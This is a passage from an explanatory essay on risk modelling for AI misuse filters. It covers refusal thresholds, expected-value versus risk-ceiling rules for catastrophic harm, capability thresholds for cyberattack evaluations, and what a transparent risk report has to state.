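A more capable model can increase both the damage from harmful answers and the benefit users get from legitimate ones. Suppose a new model doubles the damage from a harmful answer, but its users also lose twice as much from each false refusal. If the filter's compute cost stays the same, its net benefit rises from $750,000 to $1.6 million. A developer that doubled only the damage in its estimate would get $1.65 million.

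*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists two tools for handling inputs that depend on each other. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a probability for each link. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one with a chosen pattern of dependence. It can make extreme values of two inputs occur together, but the developer still needs evidence that they do.

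### Where to set the threshold

A developer should make a filter stricter as long as the extra harm it prevents is worth more than the extra refusals it causes. In the worked example, one harmful exchange does as much damage as 10,000 false refusals, so the developer should accept up to 10,000 more refusals to stop one more harmful exchange. Here are five possible thresholds for the cheap filter, with invented error rates for all but the third:

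| Recall | False positive rate | Extra refusals per extra harmful exchange stopped | Net benefit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | – | $590,000 |
| 80% | 0.02% | 1,000 | $680,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 3,000 | $750,000 |
| 95% | 0.15% | 20,000 | $700,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 212,500 | −$110,000 |

Of the five recall levels, 90% is the best. The average number of false refusals per harmful exchange stopped is misleading here. At 95% recall, stopping each of the last 50 harmful exchanges causes 20,000 false refusals, but the average is about 1,600, which sounds acceptable.

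If the filter's score is a reliable probability p that an exchange is harmful, the developer can apply the rule to each exchange. It should block when p·h is greater than (1−p)·w, which means when:

p > w / (h + w)

In the example, this is about one in 10,000.

The best threshold depends on the ratio of the damage from a harmful exchange to the cost of a false refusal, so it doesn't change if both double. If each harmful exchange did $10,000 of damage, the developer should accept up to 100,000 false refusals and choose 95%. It should do the same if it cut the cost of a false refusal to three cents, for example by letting a weaker model answer.

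### Catastrophic losses

People who agree on every input can still disagree about what to do when a failure could kill many people. Some would use expected value, which multiplies each loss by its probability. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this to the risk of human extinction from AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If spread over 20 years, that risk could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

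Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks. They consider such analysis a better guide for democratic governments than arguments from the value of the distant future, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

Tiny probabilities can determine the result. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people costs about $22 trillion at Righetti's value per death. If that were the only harm, the filter in the example would pay for itself if misuse of the unprotected assistant caused such an epidemic more than once in 11 million years. Nobody can tell from evidence whether the true rate is higher or lower than that.

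Clancy shows when such disagreements matter. In his model, faster science is worthwhile if the new biological dangers it brings raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points and pose no risk of ending civilisation. Specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the added mortality differ by a factor of 20, but both are well below that limit, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 140, which can change the decision. In one version of the model, the specialists' estimate makes faster science a bad idea for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while the superforecasters' estimate makes it a bad idea only for people who value the future far more highly.

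A risk ceiling makes it possible to decide whether to release a model without putting a price on every death. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use such ceilings. American aviation regulators allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once per billion flight hours. The Dutch nuclear industry's ceiling is much stricter for large accidents, allowing a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people but one in a billion for an accident that kills 1,000. The permitted probability is 10,000 times lower for a death toll 100 times higher, whereas an expected-value rule would make it only 100 times lower.

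Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Below it, companies must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the example, comparing costs and benefits favours 90% recall. Moving to 95% costs $2 for each dollar of harm avoided, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, while moving from 95% to 99% costs $21. A developer between the two limits might therefore choose 95%, but the ceiling of one in 5,000 would require 99%.

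Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk ceiling in advance stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. But ceilings rely on the same uncertain probabilities as expected value, and they give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Industries and countries also disagree on the right level, with the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues recommend using ceilings to inform, but not determine, decisions about AI until risk estimates become more reliable.

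In the meantime, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which require safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. This lets companies be cautious without estimating the probability of harm. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. The threshold would still apply if their dollar estimates were wrong. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

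A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk estimate, but chance still affects the result. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero to avoid relying on a single lucky attempt, but with the type of interval they use, one success always meets that requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would also have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

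*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds mostly indicate whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is. A developer can use them to decide when to add safeguards, but not whether to spend $150,000 or $3 million a month on them. To decide how much to spend, the developer needs at least a break-even risk, such as the figure of one epidemic in 11 million years, and a judgement about whether the true risk is likely to be higher.

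### What others need to check an estimate

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges a risk model by whether its assumptions are transparent, whether data support its values, and whether the modelers tested how much each input changes the result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends risk thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

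The baseline needs particular care. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers measure the risk their models add against different baselines. If two companies release equally capable models and each includes the other's model in its baseline, each can conclude that its own model adds no risk, even if the two models together add a lot.

It also helps to publish the model itself. Righetti put a copy of his online so that readers can enter their own assumptions. A report on the worked example would have to state at least the following:

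| Item | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| Decision and baseline | Adding the filter, compared with the same assistant without it; other companies' models stay as they are |
| Whose costs and benefits count | Everyone's, including blocked users and victims |
| Unit and period | Exchanges per month |
| Harms included | One average for all misuse; a real report should list each kind separately |
| Value, range and source of each input | Base rate of 1 in a million, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000; invented |
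| Medians or means | The $1,000 of damage is a mean |
| Error rates at the same threshold | 90% recall with 0.05% false positives |
| How hard attackers tried | Not modelled; 90% applies to single exchanges |
| Dependence between inputs | None assumed |
| Displacement | None assumed |
| Break-even values | Base rate of 1 in 6 million, damage of $167, recall of 15% |
| Effect of extreme cases | All of the $1,000 comes from a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss |
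| Decision rule, set in advance | Install the filter if its expected net benefit is positive |
| When to repeat the estimate | After a new model, a new feature or a published jailbreak |
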